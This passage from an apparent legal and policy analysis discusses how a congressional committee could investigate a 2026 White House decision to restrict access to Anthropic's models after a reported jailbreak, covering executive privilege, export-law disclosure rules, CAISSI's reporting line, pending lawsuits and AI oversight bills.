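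Fall would probably be the best first witness. As a former official, he may not need White House approval to testify, and he knows what the testers did. He could list the tests, the dates and the people who received the results without discussing advice. He would be wise to ask for a subpoena first, in case his answers included Anthropic's trade secrets.

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* named several others who joined parts of the discussions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, holds a Senate-confirmed post and so could not claim immunity. Walker Barrett, a White House policy aide, would have only a weak claim to it. Will Scharf, then the White House staff secretary, also took part. His rule requiring sign-off for agency witnesses now applies to officials who could describe those discussions, so a committee could reasonably ask him to leave those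 approvals to someone else.

### Evidence outside the White House

A committee could learn much about the June decision without testimony from any of the six. Amazon has its own report on the jailbreak, which Anthropic has reviewed, and neither company can claim executive privilege for itself. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. Each can say whom it called and what it warned about, although Trump's November order to federal contractors would probably apply to Amazon.

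Congress could also get information through export law. Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), the Commerce Department must give any information it has obtained under the export rules to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could therefore ask for Anthropic's submissions before January. The committee could not publish the confidential parts unless it voted that keeping them secret was against the national interest.

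The law covers only what the Commerce Department obtained, which probably does not include its officials' opinions. It may not cover Amazon's report either, because Jassy took his warning to the Treasury. But Anthropic must have told Commerce a lot about its safeguards and customers to get the controls lifted, and that correspondence would show which of the administration's reasons Commerce was pursuing.

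### Jay Clayton's three roles

Clayton's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, did not exist in June, so he is mainly a witness to later decisions. He has to appear as Director of National Intelligence, and leading the task force does not change this.

The task force does give Clayton a better argument for declining particular questions. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the task force also coordinates the government's dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups. A recommendation Clayton sends to Trump about a model would have strong protection, but his messages to an AI company or a consumer group would have almost none. His messages to the other three leaders would fall somewhere between, depending on whether the four were preparing advice for Trump or running the government's AI policy.

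Clayton also runs the White House cyber office for now, so a subpoena for Cairncross's June records would go to him or his successor there. He could not refuse to produce them by arguing that he was not involved.

### Whether CAISSI's reporting line strengthens privilege

Two former officials told the Associated Press about a request that CAISSI's staff report informally to a White House office, but they apparently did not say which office. This makes some difference, because OSTP has to answer freedom of information requests and the chief of staff's office does not.

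The arrangement would help the administration if White House aides now ask for evaluations that CAISSI used to produce on its own initiative. An aide who asks for a memo on every important model could bring much of CAISSI's written judgements under the presidential communications privilege. The administration might even argue that testers who report to an aide have become part of the aide's staff, so the privilege should cover drafts that nobody in the White House has seen.

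That further argument is weak. Commerce still employs and pays the testers. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument about pardon staff in the Judicial Watch case. CAISI also does a lot besides advising Trump, such as helping companies find weaknesses in their safeguards, and a result it shares with the company is harder to describe as a confidential communication with the White House.

The informality could also hurt the government, which would have to prove that a particular aide requested a particular memo to help advise the president. An unwritten arrangement leaves little proof of that. So the new line probably strengthens the claim over memos that aides requested, but does very little to strengthen it over the logs and scores that CAISSI keeps.

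The arrangement may matter more in practice than in court. If a White House office sees every evaluation, lawyers there can insist on reviewing each file before Commerce hands it over, and that can take months. Critics told the Associated Press they also feared officials would alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought testers closer to Trump might get more attention and money. The arrangement does help accountability in one way, because White House officials who receive the evaluations directly cannot easily say later that nobody told them about a danger.

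Arvind Raman, who runs both NIST and CAISSI, could clear up much of this in one hearing. A committee should ask him which office made the request, who made it and when, and whether anyone in that office has asked for changes to a draft. His answers would not reveal advice to the president.

### What Congress asked for and what it received

In June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what the legal basis for the export controls was and when access would return. The controls ended later that month, which settled the question of access.

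On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent a broader letter asking for an explanation within 30 days of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. That was sensible, because it makes it harder for officials to withhold the whole answer because of one secret. Neither letter seems to have produced a public reply. In the same month, members of Congress also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing.

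By then the White House had finished its framework for testing advanced models. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. According to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, two Democratic senators asked on 6 October how far the industry had influenced the framework. It was still secret on 30 October, when the government refused to give Protect Democracy any of its records. Developers, unlike the public, had a chance to comment. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted that the White House had sent developers a draft by late July.

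Members of Congress may have received unannounced classified briefings. Kratsios testified in July that CAISI could use more money, but members have heard very little in public about any particular decision. Reporters have learned more from anonymous officials, including how many organizations had access to Mythos, which agencies wanted export controls and who joined the calls with Amodei. Leaks like these do not waive the president's privilege, but they make it harder to argue that the deliberations are too sensitive for a committee to hear about, and they help the committee decide what to ask.

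Protect Democracy's lawsuit is the most likely to make the framework public. Another suit, over the export controls, looks less promising. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued in June, saying that losing Anthropic's models threatened its existence. A judge might normally order the agency to produce the record of its decision, but the controls ended on 30 June, so a court could well find there is nothing left to decide. Export law also exempts these decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency, which leaves mostly constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce exceeded its powers.

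### What the new majority plans

The incoming Democrats have promised many investigations, but their statements in late November were mostly about Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries promised an inquiry into Lutnick's Commerce Department. Senator Andy Kim wanted Lutnick and Bessent to testify under oath to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Hendrix and Jackson. The committee had been due to hear Lutnick and Jensen Huang on 3 December, but it dropped Lutnick as a witness.

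Both men were also central to the decision on Fable and Mythos, so a hearing about chips would be a good opportunity to ask them about models. The committee would have to define the hearing's subject in advance to include models, or Lutnick could object that he was there to testify only about Nvidia.

The Senate has not settled who will lead on AI either. Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint House-Senate committee, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said what he prefers. Lau and colleagues reported that a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety plans to look into incidents quickly. Its more than two dozen members could exchange information with companies and intelligence officials, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

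### What the pending bills would require

The bill closest to CAISSI's work is Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would write the center into law and increase its budget. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentioned any requirement that the center publish its evaluations or send them to Congress. A permanent center would be harder to sideline, but judging by those reports, the White House could still tell it to stop publishing.

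Most of the other bills would make companies report to the government. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo two outside audits a year and report serious incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. Trahan is also reworking the FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

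Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing advanced models before release but leave incident reporting voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is about whether a developer can shut a system down, and Congress would probably learn little from it about government decisions. The House's defense bill would create an incident reporting program inside the Pentagon and protect whistleblowers who use it.

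Reports from companies would have been useful in June, because regulators might have heard about the jailbreak through a regular channel instead of from one executive on the phone. But under these bills, as described, Congress would not learn what the government's testers had concluded or whether anyone with the power to decide had read their conclusions. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can change it when they do.

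A short addition to the law would fill much of that gap. It could require any official who restricts a model, or asks a company to hold one back, to notify the relevant committees within a few days. The notice would state the legal authority for the action, whether CAISSI had tested the model, and the date the official received the results. It would not include anyone's advice, so the White House would have little basis for claiming privilege. If this rule had existed in June, Congress would have known within a week whether Lutnick had seen his own department's test results before he sent the letter.
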